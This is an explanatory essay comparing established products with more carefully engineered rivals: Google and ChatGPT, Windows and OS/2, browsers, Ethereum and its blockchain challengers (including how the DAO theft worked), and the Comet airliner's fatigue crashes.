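Google still had about 90% of the search market in June 2026, and its parent company had just reported record revenue, according to *Google dominance is cracking in the AI era* (Stan, 2026). Clubic's *Et si Google n'était plus intouchable face à ChatGPT et l'IA ?* (2026) put the company's first-quarter revenue at $109.9 billion, up 22% in a year, but also reported that Google's search share was falling faster than ever.

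That share compares Google only with other search engines, so it leaves out chatbots, which are most of the new competition. In November 2026, OpenAI's Adam Fry said that ChatGPT received about one-fifth as many search-like queries as Google (Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). If Google handles 90 of every 100 search-engine queries, ChatGPT would add another 18, and Google's share of all 118 would be about 76%. This figure is rough and depends on what OpenAI counts as "search-like". Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT’s Search Volume Is Now a Fifth of Google’s*, points out that the comparison lacks a baseline and that independent analysts and Google's earnings give a less clear picture.

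So far, people have mostly used chatbots alongside Google instead of replacing it. The web-analytics firm Similarweb found that 95% of ChatGPT users still used Google (Southern, 2026, *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both*). Southern also describes other research that found people were searching less and clicking on fewer results. Google can therefore keep almost all its users and still lose some of their searches.

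ChatGPT has taken more of those questions than DuckDuckGo did in 18 years, by offering a different kind of answer rather than by collecting less data. Google had its own chatbot before ChatGPT appeared but had not released it. It is now defending itself by adding the new technology to the search box people already use. The May 2026 redesign, the box's biggest in 25 years, lets people ask longer questions and add pictures, videos and files. An analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *Google seeks to reinvent search as AI competition intensifies with OpenAI* (2026) thinks Google will win if it convinces people that they need not go elsewhere for AI answers. Google has also gained chatbot users. By June 2026 ChatGPT's share of the chatbot market had fallen below half for the first time as more people chose Google's Gemini, according to Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026).

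## How Windows kept its lead over sturdier operating systems

Changing operating systems in the 1990s usually meant giving up programs, whereas anyone could try a new search engine in a minute. An operating system is the software that runs a computer's other software, and a program written for one will not normally work on another. Microsoft's Windows has led on personal computers since the early 1990s, even though IBM's OS/2 was less likely to crash. Microsoft put serious effort into security only after it had won, and the delay did it little harm. It later lost the browser market, where users gave up much less by switching.

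### The first capable graphical system on cheap PCs

Xerox and Apple sold graphical systems, in which people click on icons instead of typing commands, before Microsoft released Windows. Xerox's came out in 1981 and Apple's Macintosh in 1984, but each ran only on its maker's own expensive machines. Most businesses were buying IBM's PC or one of its cheaper imitations, which used Microsoft's text-based MS-DOS. MS-DOS had become the leading system for such PCs because IBM chose it for its first models, according to the *Findings of Fact* that the US District Court for the District of Columbia issued in 1999 in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft.

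Microsoft began selling Windows in 1985 as a graphical layer on top of MS-DOS. It was slow and had few programs. Windows 3.0, released in May 1990, was the first version that worked well enough for wide use. It ran on many of the PCs businesses already owned, and it ran their old MS-DOS programs as well as new graphical ones. Macintosh owners had been using graphical programs for years. Microsoft itself presented Windows 95, released eleven years after the Mac, as the first system for ordinary PCs with the kind of integrated features the Mac had.

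### What made OS/2 sturdier

IBM and Microsoft began developing OS/2 together as a replacement for MS-DOS and released it in December 1987. They ended their partnership in the early 1990s, and IBM continued developing it alone. Although OS/2 came out before the first successful version of Windows, IBM's much-improved versions of 1992 and 1994 had to compete with a Windows that was already established.

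Programs written for Windows 3.0 shared the same memory, and each ran until it handed back control. A faulty program could overwrite another's data, or keep control and freeze the whole computer. OS/2 2.0, released in 1992, gave each program its own protected memory and interrupted any program that ran too long, so a faulty one usually crashed without affecting the others. But its programs all received keystrokes and mouse clicks through a single queue, so one that stopped responding could still lock up the screen.

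OS/2 needed more memory to be this sturdy, and memory was expensive at the time. OS/2 2.0 required at least 4 megabytes, while Windows 3.0 could run in about 1. IBM accepted the higher requirement to make a more dependable product, so OS/2 was careful by a modest standard, though it protected mainly against accidents, and a malicious program could still delete a user's files.

Microsoft soon built similar protection into Windows NT, which it released in 1993 mainly for businesses. Most home users didn't get this protection until 2001, when Microsoft released Windows XP, which was built on NT. By then OS/2 was no longer a serious competitor.

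### The applications barrier

Jackson blamed OS/2's failure on what he called the applications barrier to entry. People choose an operating system for the programs it runs, and software companies write first for the system with the most users. A program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so its maker wants as many buyers as possible, and adapting it to a second system costs more. The relevant chapter of his findings, available as the US Department of Justice's *The Applications Barrier to Entry* (2006), gives these figures for the late 1990s:

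| System | Programs | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | Over 70,000 | Dominant |
| Mac OS | Over 12,000 | Too few programs for most Windows users to switch |
| OS/2 Warp | About 2,500 | Peaked at 10% of the market for Intel-compatible PCs |
| BeOS | About 1,000 | Some 750,000 users, nearly all of whom also had Windows |

Even with Macs included, Windows had more than 80% of the market, according to the court's conclusions of law, which PBS published.

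A new system could attract many users if enough software companies supported it, but each company preferred to wait for the others. Jackson saw one incentive to go first, since the first company to write a spreadsheet for a new system would get every user who needed one. But that incentive disappeared once each major category had one program, and users still lacked the variety and familiar names that Windows offered.

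IBM spent tens of millions of dollars trying to attract developers to OS/2 Warp, the 1994 version. It also tried to copy the parts of Windows that programs depend on, so that OS/2 could run Windows software. Similar compatibility had helped RCA's colour television, but RCA had to match only the signals that old sets could receive, which did not change. Microsoft kept adding to Windows, and IBM never caught up. In 1996 IBM stopped courting developers and turned to customers such as banks, eventually charging about two and a half times the price of Windows 98. IBM had calculated in 1995 that its own PC business would lose 70% to 90% of its sales volume if it did not install Windows 95.

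The Cato Institute's *Microsoft's Applications Barrier to Entry* challenges Jackson's reliance on the 70,000 Windows programs. That number does overstate how many programs a rival needed, because each user runs only a small fraction of them. But different users, such as accountants and architects, need different programs, and the Mac's 12,000 had not been enough to threaten Windows.

Microsoft's conduct also hurt IBM. The court found that Microsoft had punished IBM for promoting rival software and had withheld IBM's Windows 95 licence until minutes before the launch. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the central finding that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly, but threw out an order to split the company. It is hard to say how OS/2 would have done without this conduct. Its sturdiness was a real advantage, but losing some unsaved work in a Windows crash was a smaller problem than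 losing access to most PC software by moving to OS/2.

### How worms made Microsoft more careful

Microsoft had good commercial reasons to neglect security. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that the company's supposed philosophy, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", was rational where network effects are strong. A supplier that arrives early can win the market and fix its product later. Strict security would also have made Windows harder to write programs for, and Microsoft needed developers more than it needed cautious users. Users, in turn, had little incentive to pay for security that mainly protected other people. Anderson repeated the economist Hal Varian's observation that someone might pay $100 to protect their own computer but not $1 to stop it from attacking somebody else's.

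In July 2001 the Code Red worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another, infected more than 350,000 computers in less than a day. It used a flaw in Microsoft's web server software and directed the infected machines to flood the White House's website with traffic. Another worm, Nimda, followed in September. Michael Howard, a Microsoft security specialist, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that the two worms led some customers to rethink their use of the server software. They could switch to the free Apache server, which was already more popular, without visitors to their websites noticing. Microsoft was under pressure in a market where the applications barrier protected it much less.

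On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees that "Trustworthy Computing" was the company's highest priority. When features and security conflicted, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo and suggested it might be a public-relations exercise. It noted that Microsoft had endured years of public humiliation before it stopped its Outlook email program from launching malicious files automatically.

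The company did, however, halt work on Windows the next month and set 8,500 engineers to reviewing the existing code for security flaws. The engineers trained first, filling a 950-person room twice a day for five days, according to Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security*. Microsoft planned to stop for a month but needed nearly two.

Even that many people could not find every bug. Anderson had given an example in which Windows contains a million bugs. A lone attacker with 1,000 hours a year for testing finds one. A defender with 10 million hours finds 100,000, but there is still only a 10% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. His example suggests that removing a whole class of bugs does more good than finding them one at a time. One such class is the buffer overflow, in which a program receives more data than it has reserved space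 for and the excess spills into neighbouring memory. An attacker can use this to make the computer run hostile code. Microsoft changed its compiler, the tool that turns programmers' code into working software, so that programs would check for certain overflows and shut down when they found one.

At first the effort seemed to be working. In January 2003 Redmond Channel Partner's *Nearly One Year Later Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* quoted a long-time Microsoft watcher who called 2002 "an incredibly quiet year". Ten days later the Slammer worm spread around the world within minutes through Microsoft's database software, and in August the Blaster worm hit home computers running Windows XP. Microsoft had already issued fixes for the flaws that both worms exploited, but many customers had not installed them.

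Windows XP Service Pack 2, a free update released in August 2004, dealt with that problem more directly. It turned on a firewall that blocked most unexpected connections from other computers, which would have kept Blaster out of an unpatched machine. Windows XP had always included a firewall, but Microsoft had left it off by default. The update also pressed users to install future fixes automatically. Thurrott's *Programming Windows* says that it made bigger internal changes than most new versions of Windows, and that Microsoft had paid only "lip service" to the security campaign in earlier releases. Some existing programs stopped working properly, the kind of disruption Microsoft had previously avoided.

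### What the delay cost Microsoft

*Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security* (Fisher, 2002) reported that by July 2002 Microsoft had spent more than $100 million on the campaign, mostly on the halt. Microsoft later put the cost of training more than 13,000 Windows staff at over $200 million. It could easily afford either sum, having made over $1.5 billion in profit in a single quarter of 2002.

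The time lost to the security drive is harder to measure, because the drive explains only part of the sixteen-month delay to Microsoft's next server system. Microsoft had hoped to release the system by the end of 2001 but did not ship it until April 2003. Galli (2002), in *Security Initiative Delays .Net Server*, called it the security drive's first casualty. But the system was already late before Gates wrote his memo, and Cherry (2002), in *Windows .NET Server Delayed*, suspected that other development problems had contributed.

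Service Pack 2 also took engineers away from Windows Vista, the successor to XP, which consumers could not buy until January 2007. Vista had worse problems than a shortage of staff, and Microsoft had restarted much of the work in 2004. In 2006 Apple began running television advertisements that mocked PCs for catching viruses. The Mac gained some users, but Windows was still on about nine in ten personal computers at the end of the decade. (Some of the Mac's safety came from being unpopular, since a worm aimed at Windows could reach far more machines.)

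Little evidence suggests that Microsoft lost its lead in any market because of the delay. Customers who wanted a new Windows mostly kept using the old one, because their programs still worked on it and would not work elsewhere. The barrier that had allowed Microsoft to neglect security also gave it time to improve. An entrant that still had to convince developers it would survive would have taken a greater risk by stopping work for two months.

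### Why Internet Explorer lost

Microsoft had also been late to browsers. Netscape released Navigator, the first widely popular commercial browser, in December 1994, and Microsoft followed with Internet Explorer in July 1995. Navigator also threatened Windows, because if developers could write programs that ran inside a browser, users would care less about which operating system they had. Microsoft gave Internet Explorer away and built it into Windows. By June 2004 about 95% of American web users had it, according to the measurement firm WebSideStory.

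After Internet Explorer beat Navigator, Microsoft let it stagnate, releasing version 6 in 2001 and version 7 only in 2006. The browser allowed websites to install small programs called ActiveX controls, which could do anything on a computer that its user could. In June 2004 criminals planted code on legitimate websites that exploited other flaws in the browser to steal visitors' passwords. The US government's computer emergency team listed switching browsers as one possible defence. Internet Explorer had been gaining share for years, so any fall was unusual, but its American share dropped by only about one percentage point over the following month.

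Firefox, which the non-profit Mozilla Foundation released that November, did not support ActiveX. It also blocked pop-up advertisements and could open several pages in tabs, so users had reasons to like it even if they never thought about security. Google released Chrome in September 2008, partly to make sure that no other company's browser stood between it and its search users. StatCounter, which estimates shares from visits to a large sample of websites, recorded these worldwide percentages:

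| Month | Internet Explorer | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 65 | 27 | 1 |
| January 2010 | 55 | 32 | 6 |
| January 2011 | 46 | 31 | 16 |
| January 2012 | 37 | 25 | 28 |
| May 2012 | 32.1 | 25.6 | 32.4 |

Chrome's design resembled OS/2's. It ran tabs as separate processes, so one faulty page was less likely to crash the others, and it confined them in a "sandbox" with little access to the computer. Like OS/2, it used more memory as a result. But most websites worked in any modern browser, so Chrome users gave up almost nothing and could keep Internet Explorer for the few sites that needed it.

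Chrome was also noticeably fast at running the complicated web pages that were becoming common, and Google was unusually well placed to promote it. Google advertised Chrome on its home page and on television, and paid other companies to include it with their software. From 2010, European regulators also made Microsoft show many Windows users a menu of rival browsers.

Security probably explains Firefox's first few million users better than it explains Internet Explorer's defeat. Microsoft improved Internet Explorer's security in 2004 and again with versions 7 and 8, yet its market share kept falling. Firefox also lost share once Chrome became popular, although its main appeal to cautious users had not changed. Both declines suggest that security was not the main reason people switched browsers, though Internet Explorer's bad reputation may have outlasted some of its faults.

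Internet Explorer stayed dominant in South Korea long after it had declined elsewhere. Banks and shops there had built their security around ActiveX, the feature that made the browser dangerous, so customers needed Internet Explorer to pay for things online. Microsoft had no such protection in most other countries. It rebuilt its newer browser, Edge, on Chrome's open-source code in 2020 and retired Internet Explorer two years later.

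### How phones went around Windows

Windows still had 76.36% of desktop use in September 2026, according to StatCounter figures cited in Galov's *Mobile and Desktop Operating Systems Market Share*. Apple had about 16.8%, and Linux, a free operating system, had 4.54%. In mid-2026, an error in StatCounter's data had briefly put Windows below 60%. PurePC's *Windows 11 wciąż liderem* (2026) reported that Windows's rivals were still far behind in October.

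Windows falls behind Android when phones are included. Google's Android had 42.54% of use across all devices in September and Apple's iOS had 19.45%, which left about 38% for Windows and everything else. Jackson had expected most people who bought handheld devices to keep their PCs. He was right that PCs would survive, but he did not foresee how much of people's computing would move to phones.

Microsoft released Windows Mobile in 2000, and Google bought Android partly because it feared that Microsoft would dominate phones as well as PCs, according to Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse*. But touchscreen phones needed new programs with simpler controls, so the huge range of existing Windows software was of little use. Microsoft also kept Office, its popular word-processing and spreadsheet software, off the iPhone and iPad while it finished a touchscreen version for Windows.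 When Microsoft launched Windows Phone in 2010, Apple already had about 300,000 apps. The applications barrier that had protected Windows on PCs now worked against Microsoft, which, like IBM, never attracted enough developers.

Phones also brought stronger protection to far more people than OS/2 did. Both iOS and Android keep each app away from other apps' data, and Apple checks apps before it lets people install them. Such restrictions would have broken many Windows programs, but phones were a new kind of device with no existing programs to support.

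## How Ethereum fared against more carefully engineered blockchains

In late 2026, applications on Ethereum, a network for digital money and contracts, still held about 360 times as much money as those on Cardano, Tezos and Algorand combined, even though these three rivals were well funded and more carefully engineered. A sturdier rival should have had a better chance against Ethereum than OS/2 had against Windows, because a flaw in an Ethereum program can lose people all the money they have put into it, while a Windows crash usually lost them some unsaved work. Solana, the rival that did win a noticeable share, was fast and cheap but repeatedly broke down.

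### The first programmable blockchain

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep together, adding transactions in batches called blocks. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. Bitcoin, the first blockchain, started in 2009 and did little except record payments in its own currency. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out according to fixed rules. For example, a smart contract might lend to anyone who deposits enough collateral, and sell the collateral if its price falls too far.

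Earlier projects had added specific functions to Bitcoin or to copies of it. Ethereum, which opened in July 2015, was the first widely used blockchain on which anyone could run almost any program by paying a fee. That makes it the first capable incumbent, although it had few applications at first. By the following spring its biggest application was The DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), an investment fund whose members would vote on what to finance while a smart contract handled the money. The fund raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency.

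### How the DAO theft worked

Investors who wanted to leave The DAO could ask its contract to move their share into a new fund. The contract did this in three steps:

1. Move the investor's share of the money into the new fund.
2. Pay the investor any reward owed.
3. Set the investor's balance to zero.

On Ethereum the recipient of a payment can be another smart contract, and even a tiny payment can run its code. This made the second step dangerous, though it looked harmless because The DAO owed almost no rewards. In June 2016 a thief used a contract that responded to each reward by asking to leave again. The DAO had not yet reached step 3, so it used the old balance, moved the same share a second time and paid another reward, which ran the thief's code again. Someone with a share of 100 ether who made 20 such requests, each before the previous one had finished, would get 2,000 ether before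 The DAO set the balance to zero. The thief also moved the shares to a second account just in time to avoid losing them, then moved them back and started again.

Fortune's *Ten years after Ethereum's DAO disaster, it's time to try again* (2026) compares The DAO to a cash machine that hands out money before updating the customer's balance. Programmers call this flaw re-entrancy. Setting the balance to zero before paying anything would have prevented the theft. The article puts the loss at roughly $60 million, when all the ether in existence was worth about $1.5 billion.

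Before the theft, researchers at Hacking Distributed had called for a moratorium on the fund (*Thoughts on The DAO Hack*, 2016), and a security audit of Ethereum had described re-entrancy. The DAO's own programmers had just corrected a similar mistake elsewhere in their code. Reviewers tended to check one function at a time and missed a flaw that depended on how two functions interacted.

For 27 days, The DAO's rules kept the thief from withdrawing money from a new fund. Ethereum's developers used the time to write software that would move the stolen ether to a contract from which investors could collect refunds. Most of the network adopted it on July 20, 2016. Opponents thought that a ledger was worth little if its users could rewrite it whenever enough of them disliked the result. According to Fortune (2016), they also complained that influential people lobbying for the change had invested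 in The DAO. Some opponents kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic. By September its coins were worth $119 million, and the thief still held about $7 million of them.

### Why the theft did not end Ethereum's lead

The refunds removed most of the harm to investors. People could also blame The DAO's programmers instead of Ethereum, since the network had executed the contract as written. Those who did lose faith in Ethereum had no comparable alternative. A bad accident helps a careful entrant only if its product is ready when customers are looking for one, and Cardano was still a year from launch and five years from running smart contracts.

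Ethereum already had many more users than its rivals when they arrived. Start-ups raised billions of dollars in 2017 by selling digital tokens, most of which ran on Ethereum. Tezos held its own sale that July and accepted ether as payment. Investors never claimed about 75,000 ether of their DAO refunds, which in early 2026 became a fund for improving Ethereum's security, worth nearly $220 million, according to Value the Markets' *Remembering The DAO Hack*.

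### Three attempts to build a better one

Charles Hoskinson, an Ethereum co-founder who left in 2014, started Cardano. His company hired academic cryptographers, submitted its designs to peer-reviewed conferences and wrote its software in Haskell, a programming language that makes it easier to reason mathematically about what a program will do. Cardano launched in September 2017 but could handle only payments. It added smart contracts in September 2021, six years after Ethereum.

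Cardano's design rules out the flaw that ruined The DAO. Each transaction lists in advance the exact coins it will spend, which work like banknotes with serial numbers. No note can be spent twice, so a contract can't keep paying out of a balance it has not updated. But if an exchange keeps a trading pool's money in one note, only one trader can use it in each block, and a new block comes about every 20 seconds. An early test of an exchange called Minswap ran into this problem in 2021, and developers had to build systems that collected orders and processed them together.

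Arthur and Kathleen Breitman designed Tezos for formal verification, in which a mathematical proof shows that a program meets its specification. They also wanted to avoid disputes like the one over The DAO, so coin holders vote on rule changes and the network automatically adopts the result. Tezos raised $232 million in 2017, but a dispute between the Breitmans and the head of the foundation that controlled the money delayed the network's launch until 2018.

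Silvio Micali, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, founded Algorand, which launched in June 2019. It picks a committee at random to approve each block and keeps its members secret until they have voted, so an attacker doesn't know in advance whom to bribe.

Cardano gave up years of use to get its design right, so it was clearly more careful than Ethereum had been in 2015. Tezos and Algorand gave up less time but also put a lot of work into proofs and research. This care didn't guarantee safe applications. In January 2022, thieves took about $3 million from Tinyman, an exchange on Algorand, by exploiting a mistake in its contract. In November 2025, a malformed transaction triggered an old bug in Cardano's own software and split the network into two competing ledgers for several hours.

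### How the challengers compare in 2026

DefiLlama tracks how much money people have deposited in each blockchain's lending, trading and savings applications. It also counts stablecoins, tokens designed to stay worth a fixed amount, usually a dollar. The table's figures come from DefiLlama's *Ethereum* (2026), *Solana*, *Cardano* (2026) and *Algorand*, and, for Tezos, from DefiLlama (2026). The Ethereum figures are for December 6, 2026, and the others are about a week older. The average fee is each network's daily fees divided by its daily transactions.

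| Blockchain | Held in applications | Stablecoins | Applications listed | Transactions a day | Average fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $31.3 billion | $126.7 billion | 1,756 | 2.06 million | 64 cents |
| Solana | $4.68 billion | $12.4 billion | 604 | 90.6 million | 0.4 cents |
| Cardano | $44 million | $59 million | 66 | 24,000 | 4.7 cents |
| Algorand | $24 million | $123 million | 36 | 970,000 | 0.02 cents |
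| Tezos | $18 million | $29 million | 19 | 96,000 | 0.09 cents |

The amount held in applications is measured in dollars, so it moves with the price of the deposited coins. InsideBitcoins' *Blockchains Ranked by DeFi Value Locked* put Ethereum's total at $49.6 billion on October 20. The total had dropped 37% by December 6, but the price of ether had dropped 41%, so the fall is not evidence that people were leaving. *Cardano DeFi in 2026* (2026), from the Cardano community site Cexplorer, put Cardano's total at $130 million to $140 million in February, down from a peak of more than $700 million in late 2024. Cardano's coin also lost most of its value over that period, which must explain much of the fall, though perhaps not all of it.

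Sources also use different counting rules. In mid-2026, published estimates of Ethereum's total value locked (TVL) ranged from about $60 billion to $170 billion. Algorand's own report for April 2026 counted $88 million (Pinkston, 2026, *Algorand (ALGO) Ecosystem Sees 25% TVL Growth in April 2026*). DefiLlama's lower figure excludes at least part of a $101 million application that sells shares of houses as tokens. Even if the whole application were included, Algorand's total would be less than 0.5% of Ethereum's.

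Counting stablecoins avoids most of the price problem, but many of them sit unused. USDT is the largest stablecoin, and Dune, a company that analyses blockchain data, found in early 2026 that only about a fifth of the USDT on Ethereum changed hands in a day. Ethereum also does not hold the most of every stablecoin. Dune's *A Behavioral Map of Stablecoins* (2026) reports that in June there was slightly more USDT on Tron, a cheaper network popular for payments, than on Ethereum.

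Developers are the hardest to count. The investment firm Electric Capital tracks contributors to public code, and in late 2024 it found about 6,200 a month working on Ethereum and about 3,200 on Solana. These counts leave out private work and don't measure whether anyone uses the result. Cardano, for example, has at times ranked near the top for code activity while attracting few users. The number of applications is a rough substitute, though DefiLlama's lists include abandoned applications and many that hold no money.

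Cardano looks strongest when measured by the total value of its coins, which was $5.4 billion. That was more than 120 times the value held in its applications, which suggests that most owners were betting on Cardano's future rather than using it. Ethereum's coins were still worth far more, at $173 billion. Tezos's coins were worth $248 million in total, about as much as the project had raised in 2017.

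Ethereum leads the careful challengers in money held in applications, stablecoins and coin value. These measures have different faults, but the leads are so large that correcting the faults would not put any challenger ahead.

### How Solana gained users despite its outages

Solana launched in March 2020, and its designers put speed first. It runs on powerful, expensive computers, so fewer people can afford to help check the ledger. In return, transactions cost a fraction of a cent, while an Ethereum transaction could cost more than $50 on the busiest days of 2021.

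Solana stopped for about 17 hours in September 2021 and for most of a day in February 2023, and had several shorter failures. FTX, an exchange that was one of its main backers, collapsed in November 2022. Yet by 2024 Solana had overtaken Tron to rank second to Ethereum in money held in applications, according to CryptoRank's *$90B Is Locked in DeFi. Where Does It All Sit?*. Much of its business was in memecoins, joke currencies that people trade hoping for a quick profit. Outages annoyed these traders, but they still had their coins when the network restarted.

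Ethereum kept most of the money in applications despite Solana's gains. CryptoRank put Ethereum's share at 58.8%, slightly more than a year earlier, and Solana's at 7.2%.

The users who arrived during the boom of 2021 wanted busy markets they could use cheaply, and Solana already had well-funded exchanges and plenty of things to trade. Speed and low fees alone don't explain its appeal, because Algorand was also fast, charged even less and had no comparable outages. Without busy markets, Algorand had little to offer these users.

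### Why Ethereum's users pay more

Ethereum's average fee in the table is more than 3,000 times Algorand's. Users are partly paying for liquidity, the ability to trade a large amount without moving the price much.

Many blockchain exchanges hold two currencies in a pool and set the price so that the two amounts, multiplied together, stay the same. If a pool holds X dollars and an equal value of ether, someone who pays in d dollars gets ether worth less than d at the starting price. The shortfall, as a share of d, is

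d / (X + d)

A trader who spends $100,000 in a pool with $1 million on each side loses 9.1%, or about $9,100. In a pool with $100 million on each side, the loss is 0.1%, or about $100. A fee of 64 cents hardly matters compared with that difference. By DefiLlama's figures, the exchange Uniswap held $1.6 billion on Ethereum, while Minswap, now Cardano's largest, had $11.9 million across all its pools. Better prices attract traders, whose fees attract more deposits, which improve prices further. This network effect is especially hard on a small entrant because large traders get the worst prices there.

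Ethereum's users may also be paying for safety. The network had run for more than ten years while holding enough money to make it one of the most tempting targets on the internet. Cardano could offer peer-reviewed proofs, but someone depositing $100 million might reasonably give more weight to a record of surviving attacks, which only a heavily used network can build.

### Shared tools and layer-2 networks

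Ethereum's contracts run on software called the Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM), which rivals are free to copy, so developers who learn to write for Ethereum can use the same skills on many other networks. In November 2026, DefiLlama's *EVM chain rankings by TVL* (2026) listed 374 blockchains that used the EVM. They held $66.1 billion, about 61% of it on Ethereum itself. Applications also spread easily among these chains. In InsideBitcoins' ranking, the lending service Aave was the largest application on Ethereum and on five other chains near the top of the list.

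Cardano, Tezos and Algorand required developers to learn different tools from Ethereum's, partly for safety. A team that had built a lending service for Ethereum could move it to a compatible chain with few changes but had to rewrite it for Cardano. Ethereum's programmers had also learned from its accidents and could add a guard against re-entrancy from a free library. Tezos eventually supported its own Ethereum-compatible network, Etherlink. According to Dune, since early 2025 Etherlink has offered more than $6 million in rewards to attract users and has added several established Ethereum applications. Incompatibility can't be the whole reason the three stayed small, though, since Solana's tools also differed from Ethereum's.

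Ethereum responded to high fees by moving much of its activity to layer-2 networks, which handle transactions themselves, bundle them together and record the results on Ethereum. This gives users lower fees and lets developers keep their tools. The largest of these networks is Base, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase opened in 2023. *Coinbase's Base Now Holds More DeFi Money Than Solana* (Daodu, 2026) reported that Base's applications held $5.82 billion on November 7, 2026, compared with $5.24 billion for Solana's. Daodu warned that Base's lead might reflect prices rather than money moving, because Solana's coin had fallen 18% in a month. Ethereum gets only part of the benefit, because Coinbase keeps the fees for ordering Base's transactions. Few Base users seem to mind trusting Coinbase to run that service, although it makes Base less independent than Ethereum was meant to be.

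### Ethereum's own slow change

Ethereum originally relied on proof of work, in which computers race to solve puzzles for the right to add the next block. This uses a huge amount of electricity. Under proof of stake, people who want to add blocks lock up some of their coins and can lose them if they cheat. Cardano's researchers presented a security proof for such a system in 2017, and Tezos and Algorand used proof of stake from the start.

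Ethereum's developers had always planned to switch to proof of stake, but they postponed it for years. In December 2020 they started a separate proof-of-stake chain, which ran for 21 months without handling ordinary transactions. They rehearsed the change on test networks and on copies of the real one. On September 15, 2022, they joined the new chain to the old ledger while Ethereum kept running, and its electricity use fell by more than 99%. To keep the change simple, they did not let people withdraw their locked coins until the following April. By 2026 people had locked up 41.1 million ether, according to *Ethereum is the Backbone of the Onchain Economy*, which promotes the network to financial institutions. That is about a third of all ether.

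The delay gave three rivals years to advertise a cleaner and more modern design, but it did Ethereum little harm. Like Microsoft when it turned to security after the worms of 2001, Ethereum could move slowly because its users' programs and money were already on its network. By 2022 it was also no longer obvious that the challengers were more careful than Ethereum.

### Forecasts of better replacements

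Ethereum survived, while most of the thousand or more blockchains that existed during the boom of 2017 and 2018 faded away. Many people at the time had expected the early blockchains to fail, as most of the first internet companies had, and to be replaced by something better built. Hoskinson promoted Cardano as a third-generation blockchain, after Bitcoin and Ethereum. Sceptics replied that newcomers get an early opening that narrows as network effects grow, as Facebook's rivals had found, and they were closer to the truth. Cardano missed the boom in lending and trading applications that began on Ethereum in 2020. But being early enough was not sufficient. Tezos had smart contracts two years before that boom and still failed to attract those applications, while Solana arrived in 2020 and did well.

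Quantum computing may give more carefully engineered blockchains another chance against Ethereum. Blockchains use digital signatures to prove who owns which coins, and a powerful enough quantum computer could forge the kinds most blockchains use. Baird (2026), in *Solana, Ethereum and other major blockchains advance post-quantum roadmaps*, reported on December 3 that developers were setting timetables and testing replacements as security agencies warned of new breakthroughs in code-breaking. Algorand has used quantum-resistant signatures in part of its system since 2022. This head start will attract Ethereum's users only if Ethereum is late to replace its own signatures.

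## How accidents ended the lead of the Comet airliner and of Cruise robotaxis

The Comet was the first jet airliner in service, and Cruise was the first company to charge the public for driverless taxi rides in San Francisco. Both lost their leads after accidents, although the rivals that overtook them had other advantages too. Governments had the power to shut both down, whereas no authority could shut Ethereum down after the DAO theft, and Ethereum's users had no comparable network to move to.

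### The first jet airliner

The British manufacturer de Havilland built the Comet, which began carrying passengers for the airline BOAC on May 2, 1952. It flew about 50 percent faster than propeller airliners, and more smoothly. The first version had only 36 seats and lacked the range to cross the North Atlantic, but Pan American, the leading American international airline, ordered three of a larger version that October.

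Two Comets crashed on take-off during the first year, in Rome and Karachi, because the pilots raised the nose so high that the wing lost lift. The Karachi crash killed all 11 people aboard. De Havilland then reshaped the front of the wing. In May 1953 a third Comet broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing 43.

On January 10, 1954, a BOAC Comet broke up in clear air off the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC grounded its Comets. Nobody knew the cause, but engineers suspected a fire. They made dozens of changes, and BOAC resumed flights on March 23. Sixteen days later another Comet, flying for South African Airways, broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. The British government then withdrew the Comet's certificate of airworthiness, which it needed to carry passengers.

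### What the water tank showed

The Comet cruised at up to 40,000 feet, where the air is too thin to breathe, so its cabin held air at much higher pressure than the air outside. At full height, the pressure difference pushed outwards with more than half a ton of force on every square foot of the fuselage, and this force disappeared as the aircraft came down. Metal that easily bears a load once may crack after bearing it many times, which engineers call fatigue. The crack grows a little on each flight until the remaining metal tears.

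Engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, tested a whole Comet fuselage for fatigue in a tank of water. They repeatedly pumped extra water into the cabin and let it out to imitate the pressure changes of flight, while hydraulic jacks bent the wings. They used water because it barely compresses, whereas compressed air would have blown the cabin apart and destroyed the evidence. In June 1954 the fuselage split at the corner of an opening in its side, after 1,221 real flights and 1,836 simulated ones. The Comet lost off Elba had made 1,290 flights, and the one lost near Naples only 900.

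The engineers found that stress near the window corners reached about 70% of the metal's breaking strength, far more than de Havilland's designers had expected. Wreckage that the Royal Navy raised from the seabed off Elba had a fatigue crack at the corner of an opening in the roof.

De Havilland was careful by the standards of its time. Its engineers put a section of fuselage through more than 15,000 cycles of pressure, many times what any Comet had flown. But they had earlier loaded the same section to about twice its normal pressure to check its strength. The overload slightly stretched the metal around the corners, which made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the Comets that airlines flew. The section therefore lasted longer in the test than those Comets would in service.

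### What Boeing gained from the Comet, and what it did not

De Havilland redesigned the aircraft with a stronger fuselage, and on October 4, 1958, BOAC used the new Comet 4 to open the first transatlantic jet service. Pan American followed on October 26 with Boeing's 707. The Comet reached the most valuable route first, but by then airlines had ordered far more American jets.

| Airliner | Entered service | Number built |
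|---|---|---|
| De Havilland Comet, all versions | May 1952 | 114 |
| Boeing 707, including the smaller 720 | October 1958 | 1,010 |
| Douglas DC-8 | September 1959 | 556 |

Boeing's directors had approved a prototype in April 1952, before the Comet carried its first paying passenger. The prototype cost $16 million, a huge risk because Boeing had no committed customers. It first flew on July 15, 1954, three weeks after the Comet fuselage split in the tank. Boeing had therefore settled the general shape of its jet, with swept wings and engines hanging below them, before anyone could explain the crashes.

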